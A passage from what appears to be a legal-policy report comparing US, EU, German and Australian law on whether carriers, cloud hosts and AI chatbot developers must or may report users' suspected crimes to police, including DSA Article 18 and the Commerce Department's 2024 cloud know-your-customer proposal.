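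The other argument comes from the case of Adrian Pina, who was charged with murdering his brother Samuel. Pina wanted Samuel's social media posts and messages, hoping they would show that Samuel was violent. Snap and Meta said the Act prevented them from handing these over. The California Court of Appeal disagreed in 2024, holding that the companies fell outside the Act's restrictions because they could access and use customers' information for their own business purposes. The Act protects material held by a remote computing service only if the provider is authorised to access it solely for storage and processing. Many AI developers train models on users' conversations unless the user opts out, so the ruling would seem to cover them too.

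The Electronic Frontier Foundation and two other groups asked the California Supreme Court to overrule this decision. They argued that people can reasonably expect a provider to keep their messages private even though it can access them. The Court of Appeal's reading would also, oddly, let a company escape the duty to keep messages confidential by making more use of them.

The better reading seems to be that chatbot developers are covered, because a chatbot mostly stores and processes what users send. But the arguments against coverage are strong enough that a developer cannot be sure, and whether it is covered affects what it can report.

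| | If the Act covers the chatbot | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| May the developer report a threat to life? | Yes, under the emergency exceptions | Yes, subject to other privacy law and its own promises to users |
| May it report a fraud or a past crime? | Only if another exception applies, such as consent | Yes, on the same conditions |
| How do police obtain the conversation? | Generally with a warrant | Perhaps with a subpoena, unless the Fourth Amendment requires a warrant |
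| Does § 2258A require it to report CSAM? | Yes | Doubtful |
| Must it report a threat to life? | No | No |

Coverage by the Act would therefore benefit a developer's users but limit the developer's freedom to report. Company policy can give users some of the same protection, though a company can change its policy much more easily than Congress can change a statute. OpenAI says that, except in emergencies, it discloses users' content to American police only in response to a warrant or equivalent, while xAI's policy also mentions subpoenas and court orders. Pervaiz (2026), in *The Stored Communications Act at 40*, notes that the Act's definitions also shape Section 702, a major foreign surveillance power.

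### Duties to help when the authorities ask

Carriers have extensive duties to help the police, but only in response to a request. The best known come from the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA), which Congress passed in 1994 because new digital telephone equipment was making wiretaps harder. A carrier must build its network so that it can isolate one customer's communications and deliver them to investigators who have a court order or other legal authority. In 2005 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) extended this requirement to broadband providers and to internet telephone services that connect to the ordinary telephone network.

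Carriers have no reason under CALEA to look for suspects, because the police choose the target. An employee of the carrier must then start the interception. The carrier does not have to decrypt a customer's messages unless it supplied the encryption and holds the key. A chatbot is probably an "information service", which CALEA exempts, so its developer would not have to build in a wiretap.

Some states now require carriers to disclose a phone's location in an emergency, rather than only permitting it. In 2007 a man abducted 18-year-old Kelsey Smith from a shop's car park in Kansas and killed her. Her carrier, Verizon, took four days to give investigators her phone's location, and searchers then found her body within about an hour. Kansas and many other states have since passed laws that require carriers to provide the location when police ask for it in an emergency. The police still have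 to know that someone is in danger before they can ask.

Carriers must also help trace illegal robocalls, the automated calls that many fraudsters use. A call may pass through several carriers, each of which knows only which company it received the call from and which company it passed the call to. Investigators therefore start with the carrier that delivered the call and work back to the one that let the caller onto the network. Under a 2019 law, the FCC appoints an industry body to run these traces, and every carrier in the chain must answer a request within 24 hours. A carrier that refuses risks removal from an FCC database, after which other carriers must block its calls.

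FCC rules also require carriers to take steps to stop their customers from making illegal calls. A carrier that notices a customer placing thousands of ten-second calls may have to cut that customer off, but the tracing rules do not require it to tell anyone. Tracing could suit AI misuse that passes through several companies, such as a developer and a business that builds products with its model.

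Australia goes further than the United States by requiring carriers to report some matters without being asked. Canada's bill on social media and chatbots excludes basic connectivity.

### Confidentiality in the European Union

In the European Union, the ePrivacy Directive of 2002 likewise requires member states to protect the confidentiality of communications and of traffic data, such as who contacted whom and when. Member states may limit this protection by law to fight crime. The directive originally applied to traditional carriers, but since December 21, 2020 it has also covered messaging apps, webmail and internet telephony.

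This change stopped companies from scanning private messages for CSAM, because the directive contained no exception for voluntary scanning. The EU adopted a temporary exception in 2021 and extended it in 2024 while it negotiated a permanent law on child sexual abuse. Those negotiations were still going on as the extension neared its end in April 2026.

In December 2025 the European Commission proposed extending the exception for another two years. According to the European Parliament's *Child sexual abuse online* (2026), Parliament wanted a shorter and narrower extension but could not agree on one with the member states' governments, and on March 26 it rejected the proposal by 311 votes to 228, with 92 abstentions. The exception lapsed after April 3.

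Governments tried again in July with a new regulation. Members of the Parliament voted 314 to 276 to reject it, but at that stage a rejection needed a majority of all members, including those who were absent. The Parliament instead amended the text to exclude end-to-end encrypted messages, including those on WhatsApp and Signal, and the governments accepted the change on July 23. Voluntary scanning has been legal again since the end of July, and the new exception runs until April 3, 2028, according to the CADE Project's *Council of the EU approves interim rules to resume voluntary detection*.

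Companies do not have to scan, but those that rely on the new exception must report every "reasoned and verified suspicion" of online child sexual abuse without delay to the police or to an organisation that works against such abuse. The text reproduced in the Council of the European Union's *Outcome of the European Parliament's second reading* (2026) also requires a person to confirm any suspected grooming, and any image not previously identified as CSAM, before the company reports it. American law lets the provider decide whether to make that check. Under the EU exception, software that scans text may look for patterns that point to abuse but must not be able to determine what the conversation is about.

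A chatbot could hardly meet that last condition, since it has to process the meaning of a message to answer it. But the condition probably does not apply to chatbots, because EU law defines these messaging services as ones that let people exchange information with each other, and a chatbot user exchanges it with a machine. If so, the general data protection rules, rather than the ePrivacy Directive, determine whether an AI developer may scan a conversation and pass it to the police.

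## Cloud hosting companies

A cloud host may store a customer's files and run the customer's software for years, whereas a carrier handles the customer's data for a fraction of a second. Even so, the host may have little idea what the files and software are for.

### What a host knows about its customers

Cloud hosts know at least roughly who pays them. American hosts normally require an email address and a payment method to open an account, but the other data they collect varies, according to the public comments summarised in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). A criminal with a stolen card may still be able to open an account. Hosts usually know large customers much better because those customers negotiate contracts.

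Hosts also measure whatever they charge for, such as the number and type of chips, the hours of use and the network traffic. They can use these figures to guess what kind of work a customer is doing. Thousands of AI chips that run together for weeks and constantly exchange data are probably training a large model, whereas the load from a chatbot rises and falls with the time of day.

The purpose of a customer's work is much harder for the host to see. Hosting companies typically promise in their contracts not to look at customers' data except to run the service or obey the law. Even if only the customer holds the keys to its stored files, a machine normally has to decrypt data to work on it, so the host could in principle read it then. A newer technique called confidential computing keeps the data encrypted even in the machine's memory.

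Many of a cloud host's customers have customers of their own. A host whose servers run an AI developer's chatbot knows who the developer is, but usually cannot see who uses the chatbot or what they ask it. Hosts therefore often learn of crimes from outsiders, such as victims who trace an attack to one of the host's IP addresses and complain.

### The 2024 proposal

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed rules for infrastructure as a service (IaaS) providers, companies that rent out processing, storage or networks on which customers can run software they choose. The definition would not cover a company that offers only finished software, such as an ordinary chatbot.

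The proposal combined instructions from two presidents. In Executive Order 13984, signed on January 19, 2021, Donald Trump told the Commerce Department to make IaaS providers verify the identity of foreign customers. Joe Biden's October 2023 order on AI, Executive Order 14110, added reports on foreigners who train large models and extended the identity checks to foreign companies that resell American computing.

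The U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* (2024) would require cloud hosts to collect each foreign customer's name, address, payment details, email address, phone number and IP addresses, and to verify the customer's identity before opening an account. Hosts would have to do the same for anyone who owned at least 25% of a corporate customer, and keep the records for two years after the account closed or was last used. One stated purpose was "to facilitate law enforcement requests for such records". Commerce was concerned that foreign hackers rent American servers, attack from them and quickly move to new ones. Some rent through a foreign reseller that keeps no record of who they are, so police who demand customer records learn little.

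Identity checks help the police only after they have identified a suspect account. Cloud hosting companies would have sent the proposed report on AI training to the government without waiting for a request.

| Question | The report on AI training, as proposed |
|---|---|
| Who reports? | A US IaaS provider, which must also collect reports from its foreign resellers |
| What is the trigger? | "Knowledge" of a transaction with a foreign person that results, or could result, in the training of a large AI model that could aid malicious cyber activity |
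| Who receives the report? | The Commerce Department |
| How fast? | Within 15 calendar days of the transaction or of learning about it; within 30 days of the transaction for a reseller's report |
| What must it contain? | The customer's identity, contact and payment details, and the size, dates, chips and security of the training run |
| What is the civil penalty? | Up to $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater |
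| What is the criminal penalty, for wilful violations? | A fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison |

Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* explains that "knowledge" here includes awareness that something is highly probable, as well as actual knowledge, and that the government can infer this awareness from wilful blindness. A host could not avoid the duty by ignoring an obvious training run, though wilful blindness might let it avoid the duty under § 2258A, the CSAM statute.

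The list of worrying capabilities was very broad. It included help with disinformation and with tricking people into revealing passwords, which almost any good language model can provide, so the technical threshold mattered far more than the list. Until the Commerce Department set a threshold in later rules, Biden's order covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations on a very large cluster. If Nvidia's H100 chips rent for $2 an hour each and run at 40% of their top speed, a training run of that size would cost about $140 million, which is more than all but a few customers spend.

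The report also required no suspicion of wrongdoing. A cloud provider would have had to report a French company with an innocent plan to train a large model on American servers, but not a ransomware gang that rented ten ordinary servers.

The proposal left hosts mostly free to decide whether to report suspected crimes. They would have had to describe to Commerce their process for reporting malicious activity to the authorities. A host could also be exempted from the identity checks by running an approved programme against abuse. Such a programme might include, among other responses to a warning sign, "notifying law enforcement" or deciding that no response was needed. The closest the rule came to a duty to report crime was a clause on resellers. A host with evidence that a foreign reseller was not trying in good faith to prevent attacks would have had to take steps to close the reseller's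 account and, "if relevant", report the malicious activity it had discovered.

### Cloud companies as intermediaries

Researchers were developing a similar idea when Biden signed his order. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023), Egan and Heim proposed that American cloud companies check their customers much as banks do, keep records on those using enough computing to build a frontier model, and report high-risk customers to the government. They argued that this would allow finer control than restrictions on chip sales, because a host can limit a customer's computing or cut it off at any time, while exported chips are hard to recall. The computing threshold would have to change with the technology so that the scheme did not burden ordinary customers.

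In *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), Heim and colleagues argued that hosts should secure AI systems, keep records, verify what customers were doing and enforce the rules against violators. They argued that a host could distinguish training from everyday use, and estimate how much computing a customer had used, mostly from technical and billing data it already had. The host would not need to open the customer's files.

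That makes the proposal much less intrusive than one that relies on reading messages, but it also limits what the scheme can find. A developer that owns its data centres has no host to report it. A customer can split a training run among several hosts so that none of them sees the whole. The number of operations gives some idea of how capable a model might be, but not of what anyone intends to do with it.

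### Objections and replies

Most commenters expected Commerce's rules to be expensive. The identity checks applied only to foreigners, but a host would have to examine every new customer to find out who was foreign. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce agency that wrote the proposal, acknowledged the cost. It let companies fit their checks to their size and risks, and offered the exemption to those with good programmes against abuse, though the exemption did not cover the reports on AI training.

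Some commenters doubted that the checks would work, because skilled hackers know how to evade them. The think tank ITIF complained in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that the government had published little about the exact nature of the threat, nearly a decade after first declaring a national emergency over cyberattacks. ITIF therefore could not tell whether the benefits would justify the cost. This is a strong objection. Identity checks would probably stop careless criminals, but they don't stop a hacker who breaks into a legitimate customer's account, as Uber's attackers did.

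Commenters also worried that foreign customers would move to hosts outside the United States. They objected mainly to the Secretary of Commerce's power to restrict or ban accounts held by particular foreigners, or by anyone in a particular country. Commerce responded that the Secretary would have to consider the competitive harm to American companies before using this power, and that hosts would have at least 180 days to comply.

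Commenters wanted the rules to be consistent with European and Californian data protection law, and Commerce said it had tried to ensure this. The Stored Communications Act was arguably a bigger problem, because it protects customer records, which would have largely made up the training reports. Since a regulation cannot override a statute, Commerce would have needed to show that an exception applied.

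### Where the rule stands in late 2026

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025. A new order three days later directed agencies to identify actions taken under it that conflicted with his AI policy and to "suspend, revise, or rescind" them where appropriate, according to the text on CustomsMobile. The revocation removed the presidential instruction behind the training reports and the checks by resellers. It did not affect Executive Order 13984, the instruction behind the main identity checks.

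The rule was still a proposal in March 2025, and Commerce does not appear to have finalised or formally withdrawn it since. American hosts therefore have no duty under it to verify foreign customers or report their training runs.

Commerce has instead turned to export controls. It had held since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore rent chips in Malaysia that a seller would need a licence to ship to it in China. In January 2026 Commerce began to consider licences for some advanced chip sales to China case by case. One condition, published in the Federal Register (2026), is that the recipient screen its customers to prevent unauthorised remote access.

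A much broader rule took effect on November 19, 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre if the supplier knows the data centre will provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo, or to companies with a parent there. Data centres must investigate who owns their customers. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for significant computing power as 12 million units of "total processing performance", the measure of chip speed in the export rules. That is roughly 760 H100s. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

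Like the 2024 proposal, this rule requires companies to find out who is using their computing. However, a data centre that discovers a customer has a Chinese parent company must obtain a licence or keep its service below the threshold. The licensing requirement does not require it to report the customer for a crime.

The Remote Access Security Act, introduced in Congress by the New York Republican Michael Lawler, would extend export controls to remote access. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22, according to Introl's *BIS Export Policy Shift*. The U.S. Congress' *Cloud Security Act* (2026), introduced in the House on June 30, would let cloud companies tell Commerce when they suspect that customers associated with US adversaries are misusing their services. Companies now face legal risk if they do so, according to the Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer, Moolenaar Introduce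 Bipartisan Bill to Close Loophole*. The bill would permit these reports, whereas the Biden administration had proposed requiring companies to report.

### Reporting an attack on oneself

Cloud companies have to report some cyberattacks, but the laws that require this do not oblige them to report customers. The US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) provides for organisations in critical sectors to report a substantial attack on themselves within 72 hours, and any ransom they pay within 24 hours. The reports go to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which proposed the detailed rules in 2024.

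The European Union's NIS2 directive explicitly covers cloud companies. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident that affects their services, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and generally a final report a month later. The reports go to a national cybersecurity authority or response team. If the incident looks criminal, that body must advise the company on how to report it to the police.

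Both laws are incident-reporting laws. If hackers rent a server from a host and use it to attack a hospital, the incident is the hospital's. The host has an incident of its own only if the attack also harms the host's systems or services. The hospital's report may still lead investigators to the host, which must then answer their legal demands.

### A customer running ransomware

Suppose an American host investigates a complaint and finds that a customer is using its servers to spread ransomware, software that locks victims' files until they pay. No general federal law requires the host to tell anyone. Under the Ninth Circuit's test, silence alone is not misprision, the crime of concealing a known felony. But if the host knowingly continues to serve the customer, it risks prosecution for aiding the crime.

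Sanctions law can create a narrow duty to report. If a customer is on the Treasury Department's sanctions list, as the Russian cybercrime group Evil Corp has been since 2019, the host must stop serving it, freeze any of its property that the host holds, and report that property to the Treasury within 10 business days. The host can do this only if it knows the customer's real identity, which criminals tend to hide.

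The host may close the account under its terms of service. Giving the police the customer's name or files is harder, since the Stored Communications Act protects criminals' accounts too. The emergency exception would probably apply to an attack on a hospital, where patients could die, but not to one on an accounting firm. (In the European Union, Article 18 of the Digital Services Act would oblige a host to report a suspected crime that threatened someone's life.)

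In the accounting firm's case, the American host would probably have to rely on consent in its terms of service or on the exception for protecting its own rights and property, since the customer is abusing its machines. The Act lets a host give customer records, but not contents, to anyone outside government. If its contracts and other privacy laws allowed, the host could therefore tell the accounting firm who attacked it, and the firm could tell the FBI.

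The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 permits companies to share technical signs of an attack, such as malicious IP addresses, with the federal government, even where privacy laws would otherwise forbid it. Congress let the Act lapse in October 2025 and then revived it only temporarily, so a host should check whether it is still in force.

Before using any of these permissions, the host has to work out whether its customer is the attacker or another victim. Criminals often use accounts they have broken into, so a hasty referral could send the police to the wrong person.

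## The European Union's rule on threats to life, and Germany's earlier one

In the European Union, a hosting service that suspects a user of planning a murder has to tell the authorities. Article 18 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's main law on online services, has imposed this duty on the largest companies since August 2023 and on the rest since February 2024. Germany had introduced a broader duty in February 2022, but lost a court case over it within a month.

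### Germany's section 3a

Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) of 2017 required large social networks to delete criminal posts after a complaint. A later reform, aimed at right-wing extremism and hate crime, added section 3a, which also required the networks to report some of these posts to the police. The reporting duty took effect on February 1, 2022 and applied to networks with at least two million registered users in Germany, according to the federal government (Bundesregierung, 2023).

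The duty began only after a network had received a complaint about a post and removed or blocked it, so the network did not have to report posts that its own software had found before anyone complained. If there was concrete evidence of an offence on a statutory list, the network had to send the post to the Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA), along with the username and the IP address and port number that the user had last used. (The port number helps to tell apart mobile customers who share an IP address at the same time.) The list included murder threats, incitement of terrorist attacks, CSAM and extremist propaganda, according to JURIST's *Germany administrative court holds new online hate speech regulation violates EU law* (2022).

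Politicians and the BKA expected about 250,000 reports a year, leading to perhaps 150,000 new criminal cases, according to heise online's *Almost all reports to the BKA are made by "trusted flaggers"* (2025). Google and Meta had already sued in the summer of 2021, and Twitter and TikTok followed as the duty took effect. One objection was that the police would receive users' data before it was clear that anyone had committed a crime, according to Euronews' *German court rules against online hate-speech law* (2022). The networks had to judge the evidence themselves, so their mistakes would put innocent people's usernames and IP addresses into police databases. The companies argued that this would discourage lawful speech.

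Google and Meta won on a different argument (Etteldorf 2022, *Cologne Administrative Court*). Under the EU's E-Commerce Directive, an online company established in one member state may offer its services in the others as long as it obeys the law at home. Google and Meta run their European services from Ireland, so Germany could impose extra duties on them only under an exception. To use it, Germany had to consult and inform others first or show that the matter was urgent. On March 1, 2022, the Cologne administrative court ruled that Germany had done neither, so the two companies did not have to comply.

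Opposition members of parliament pointed out that the court had objected to the procedure, not to the reporting duty itself. The privacy objection therefore remained largely unanswered.

The ruling bound only the parties, but it ended the duty in practice. The government did not appeal, and the Federal Office of Justice, which supervised the networks, said it would treat other companies the same way unless another court disagreed. By May 2022 no network had connected its systems to the BKA's, according to the Bundesregierung's *Stand des Netzwerkdurchsetzungsgesetzes und Digital Services Acts* (2022). The government already expected the DSA to replace most of the NetzDG. According to Das NETTZ (2025), the Bundestag approved the German law implementing the DSA on March 21, 2024. That law removed section 3a.

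The BKA still runs the reporting office it opened for section 3a. The office received 36,015 reports between January 2024 and June 2025, about a tenth of the rate officials had forecast. Most came from two anti-hate hotlines and the state media authorities, and very few came from the platforms. About 61% concerned posts on X.

A German law that made chatbot developers report threats would face the same obstacle as in the Cologne ruling, because OpenAI serves Europe through an Irish company. The DSA avoids this obstacle because the same text applies in all 27 member states.

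### What Article 18 requires

Article 18 is short, and the German government calls its wording "very vague". The BKA's *FAQs* quote the article's main text and explain how German police apply it.

The duty falls on any "provider of hosting services", which includes web hosts, online forums, social networks and cloud storage, but not carriers. It generally doesn't cover private messages between people, which the American duty to report CSAM does. Many of the DSA's other duties exempt small companies, but this one applies regardless of size. Services that have filed notices include a German forum for cat owners.

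A provider must act when it "becomes aware of any information giving rise to a suspicion", a lower standard than in § 2258A, the American CSAM statute. It has no duty to report a threat on its servers that it does not know about. According to the DSA's preamble, a provider may learn of a threat from a complaint or from its own voluntary searches. Neither the article nor the preamble settles whether a provider is "aware" of a message that its software has flagged but no employee has read.

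The suspicion must concern a crime "involving a threat to the life or safety" of someone. Article 18 does not list these crimes, but the preamble gives human trafficking, child sexual abuse and terrorism as examples, and the BKA's reporting form adds violence, hate crime and "other". National law defines what counts as a crime, so the duty can differ between countries. For instance, suicide is not a crime in Germany, so Article 18 does not cover a German user who announces one, though the BKA accepts such notices.

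Article 18 applies if the crime "has taken place, is taking place or is likely to take place". Because it covers future crimes, it is much more relevant to chatbots than most reporting laws are. Reporting a user who seems likely to shoot someone is optional for an American provider but mandatory for a European hosting service. The article does not require the attack to be imminent or the victim to be identifiable.

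The provider must then "promptly" inform the police or judicial authorities, though the rule sets no deadline in hours. It must also give them "all relevant information available", which leaves providers less freedom than § 2258A does. The BKA asks for at least the facts, when they were published, the account's details, any IP address and a reference number.

The report goes to the member state where the crime has happened or may happen, or where the suspect or victim is. If the provider cannot identify that state "with reasonable certainty", it must inform the police in the country where it is established, Europol (the EU's police agency), or both. If OpenAI reported to the police where it is established, the Irish police would then have to find out where the user was.

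National regulators enforce the duty, jointly with the European Commission for the very large services. Fines for breaking the DSA can reach 6% of a company's worldwide annual turnover. Article 18 contains no safe harbour. A legal duty to report does give a company a basis under EU data protection law for sharing personal data, but the company may lose that basis if it reports someone without real grounds for suspicion.

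### No general duty to monitor

Article 8 of the DSA bars member states and regulators from requiring providers to monitor everything they transmit or store, or to actively look for signs of illegal activity. Article 18 therefore cannot require a hosting service to search its users' files for murder plans. Authorities may still order a provider to act against specific illegal content.

American law reaches much the same result through the Fourth Amendment, but the European rule protects providers and users even when no criminal trial follows. A provider that searches voluntarily also keeps the DSA's ordinary protection from liability for what its users store. This removes one reason not to search, though a provider that searches more will still have more to report. According to its preamble, the DSA provides no legal basis for profiling users to identify possible crimes, so a company that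 scores its users for dangerousness has to justify that under data protection law.

### The duty on terrorist content

An older, narrower duty comes from the EU's Terrorist Content Regulation, which has applied since June 2022. Its best-known rule requires hosting services to remove terrorist content within an hour of an official order. Article 14(5) also requires a hosting service that becomes aware of terrorist content "involving an imminent threat to life" to promptly inform the authorities that investigate crimes.

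| Question | Section 3a of the NetzDG | Article 18 of the DSA | Article 14(5) of the Terrorist Content Regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports? | Social networks with at least two million registered users in Germany | Any hosting service | Hosting services that make users' content public |
| Which harms count? | A list of crimes, including some that threaten nobody's life | Any crime that threatens life or safety | Terrorist content that involves an imminent threat to life |
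| What is the trigger? | A complaint, removal of the post and concrete evidence of a crime | Awareness of information that raises a suspicion | Awareness of the content |
| Who receives the report? | The BKA | Police or judicial authorities in the member state concerned | Investigating authorities in the member state concerned |
| What if that state is unknown? | Not applicable | Police in the provider's home state, Europol or both | The home state's contact point, and Europol |

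Suppose someone posts a video announcing that he will bomb a station tonight in the name of a terrorist group. Both European duties apply, and the BKA accepts one notice for both. If he says that he will attack the station next spring, probably only Article 18 applies. If he saves the same plan in a private cloud folder, the terrorism rule does not apply because he has not shared the plan with the public, but Article 18 still applies if the host learns of it. A company's notice under the DSA can also lead to proceedings under the terrorism rule, according to heise online's *Federal Criminal Police Office*.

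### How often companies use Article 18

Providers must publish regular transparency reports under the DSA, but these do not have to include the number of Article 18 notices. Germany offers better evidence because its government must report to parliament every year on the notices the BKA receives. The first such report, *Bericht über die Art und Anzahl der dem Bundeskriminalamt gemeldeten Straftaten*, appeared in September 2025.

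The BKA identified 1,789 notices between October 2023 and the end of 2024. Three German companies filed 1,551 of them. The chat community Knuddels filed 752, the hosting company Hetzner 403, and another chat service, Deutscher Chat, 396. The very large platforms and search engines together filed 95.

Knuddels probably did not see eight times as many threats to life as Facebook, YouTube, TikTok and the other very large companies combined. The government suspects that these larger companies are not fully meeting their duty to report, but admits that it cannot prove this from its figures. Companies can send a notice to any German police or judicial authority, and one that reaches the BKA without a label may not be counted. Companies may also be unsure which crimes to report.

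The BKA also treats the CSAM reports it receives through NCMEC as Article 18 notices. It received 207,453 of these in 2024. A company that has already filed with NCMEC needs to give the BKA only the report number. The German government could not detect any change in these reports after Article 18 began to apply, presumably because American law already required them.

The crimes in the direct notices are also unexpected for a rule on threats to life. Under the German criminal code, the BKA classed 1,055 of them as sexual offences, 62 as offences against personal freedom, which include threats, and only seven as offences against life. The BKA has learned little about planned killings from Article 18 so far. The two chat services probably explain much of this pattern, since adults use such sites to approach children.

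In 2024 the BKA judged 71% of the notices relevant to police work, including 14 about suicide, and it judged 515 irrelevant. It could identify the responsible local authority in 64% of cases, and it partly blamed poor reports for the rest. The government calls 71% a high rate and takes it as proof that the DSA is useful. American police gave a worse account of Snapchat's enticement reports. The German figures do not show how many notices led to an arrest or stopped an attack.

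### Disputes over the trigger

The European Commission has acknowledged that Article 18 "remains open for interpretation in certain areas", such as which national crimes count and what information a company must send. It wrote this in the questionnaire for a consultation of companies, police and researchers. The consultation ran from November 2025 to January 2026, and the Commission published its *Factual Summary Report on the targeted consultation on the notification of suspicions* (2026) in March.

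The software industry wants a narrower duty. BSA, a software trade association, complained in *Targeted consultation Article 18 DSA* (2026) that its members would have to learn the criminal law of 27 countries. It asked the Commission to define "becoming aware" and "giving rise to a suspicion", and to say whether companies must report harm from many months ago. It also asked whether Article 18 requires monitoring, although Article 8 seems to answer that. BSA warned that companies will report too much if they remain unsure, because automated tools and user complaints flag a lot of content without the context needed to judge it.

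BSA has an interest in fewer duties, and the German figures suggest that its members' larger peers have, if anything, reported too little so far. Still, its complaint about context is fair. A list of crimes would tell a company whether Article 18 covers stalking, for example, but it would not help a reviewer decide whether a particular user means what he writes. Section 3a had such a list, and the networks' lawyers still complained that innocent people's data would reach the police.

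BSA also noted that US law may restrict American providers from sending CSAM to foreign authorities. The Stored Communications Act could create a similar conflict over reports of threats, since its emergency exception does not cover disclosures to foreign police. A company may be able to avoid the conflict if an Irish subsidiary controls its European users' data, though that depends on where the data are and who can disclose them.

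### Is a chatbot a hosting service?

Article 18 applies to a chatbot only if it stores information at its users' request and so counts as a hosting service. The DSA does not mention chatbots. The EU adopted it in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT was released.

The argument for including chatbots starts with the fact that they store users' content. ChatGPT normally saves conversations so that users can return to them, along with any files they upload. The DSA covers private cloud storage, even though only the customer is supposed to see the files. If someone writes a murder plan in an online notebook, the notebook company is a hosting service. It would be odd if the duty did not apply when the same plan is typed into a chatbot that also saves it.

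The argument is even stronger for content that users share. OpenAI runs a public catalogue of GPTs (versions of ChatGPT that users have customised) and a developer forum. Both store what users supply and show it to others, much as a social network does. But the DSA applies its duties to each service separately, so a duty to report a threat on the forum would not automatically extend to private chats.

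On the other hand, people use a chatbot to get an answer, and storing the conversation is only a side effect. The company often saves chats by default, so it is debatable whether it stores them at the user's request. The model's replies also do not come from the user. That matters in deciding who is liable for a defamatory answer, but it matters less for Article 18, because the user's own prompt usually raises the suspicion. A temporary chat that the company soon deletes looks less like hosting than a saved one, though it could contain the same threat.

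The Commission has not settled the question. On August 31, 2026, it designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. OpenAI had declared that ChatGPT has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, the threshold for designation. OpenAI must begin to assess and reduce ChatGPT's risks to public security and users' wellbeing, among other things, by January 2027.

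The designation rests on ChatGPT's ability to search the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, note that the search function has 159.1 million users in the EU, only part of ChatGPT's total. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service", and it is unclear whether or how it will designate the chat function. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that OpenAI may have to include ordinary chats in its risk assessment anyway, as a system related to search. The Commission could then ask what the company does about users who threaten violence, even if Article 18 did not cover them.

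German authorities may conclude that the designation brings at least ChatGPT's search function under the duty. The BKA states that Article 18 binds very large search engines as well as very large platforms, and the German government describes search engines as a kind of hosting service. However, the article mentions only hosting services, and finding web pages is not the same as storing users' information. A court would probably give more weight to what ChatGPT stores than to its new designation.

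OpenAI seems to accept that at least some of its services are hosting services and online platforms, though it does not specify which. The *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, from its Irish subsidiary, covers ChatGPT, its search function, the GPT catalogue, the developer forum and the video generator Sora. In it, the company reports on notices under Article 16, which binds only hosting services, and on complaints under Article 20, which binds only online platforms. The letter does not mention Article 18, and OpenAI publishes no separate count of Article 18 notices on its transparency page. It may still have filed some, since the DSA does not require it to publish the number.

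Suppose a user in Lyon tells ChatGPT that he has bought a gun and intends to shoot his former manager. OpenAI's software flags the chat, and a reviewer believes him. If the chat function is a hosting service, OpenAI must promptly tell the French police, whatever its own policy on referrals says. If it is not, Article 18 leaves the decision to OpenAI, subject to data protection law. The EU's AI Act would not require a report either, because the incidents it requires developers to report concern their own systems.

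## Australia's duties on violent material and scams

Section 474.33 of Australia's Criminal Code requires internet access providers, hosts and platforms to tell the police about certain recordings of extreme violence. Unlike Article 18 of the DSA, it applies to carriers. Australia's Parliament passed it less than three weeks after March 15, 2019, when a gunman attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and streamed the killings live.

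### Recordings of violence

The Parliament of Australia's *Criminal Code Amendment (Sharing of Abhorrent Violent Material) Act 2019* (2019) introduced the section and defines "abhorrent violent material" narrowly. The material must be a video, image or sound recording of a terrorist act, murder, attempted murder, torture, rape or violent kidnapping. The perpetrator or an accomplice must have produced it, and reasonable people must find it offensive. A bystander's footage of a murder does not count, and neither does a re-enactment or a written description.

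A provider must report if it is aware that people can use its service to access particular material, and has reasonable grounds to believe that the material is abhorrent violent material and that the violence happened, or is happening, in Australia. The section would therefore not have required anyone to report the Christchurch video. A companion offence in section 474.34 would have required platforms and hosts to remove it, because that duty applies wherever the violence took place.

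An internet access provider can become aware of such material without seeing its customers' traffic. If an employee comes across a murder video on a public website, then on a literal reading the company must report it, because customers can reach the video through the company's connection.

A provider must report to the Australian Federal Police (AFP) "within a reasonable time". It need not report if it reasonably believes the AFP already has the details. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Abhorrent Violent Material Act Fact Sheet*, it might believe this because of widespread media coverage or because it has already told NCMEC or Interpol.

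The maximum fine for not reporting is 800 penalty units for an individual and five times that for a company. A unit was worth A$330 in December 2025, according to *Online Safety Codes and Standards Regulatory Guidance* (2025) from the eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator, so the maximums were A$264,000 and A$1.32 million. A company that fails to remove the material can be fined up to 50,000 units or 10% of its annual turnover, whichever is greater.

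Section 474.25 already imposed a similar duty for CSAM. Internet service providers and content hosts must refer CSAM to the AFP when they become aware that people can access it through their services, according to Fitzroy Legal Service's *The Law Handbook 2024* (2024). The 2019 Act raised the fine for failing to do so from 100 penalty units to 800. Under both duties, providers report without going through a clearinghouse like NCMEC.

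The duty on violent material could apply to a chatbot, but only in unusual cases. The eSafety Commissioner classes generative AI services as "designated internet services", one of the kinds of service that section 474.33 covers, so a developer might have to report a video of a real murder that a user uploaded. A user's typed statement that he intends to kill someone would not trigger the duty, and nor would an AI-generated video of a murder, because neither is a recording of real violence.

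### Criticism of the 2019 Act

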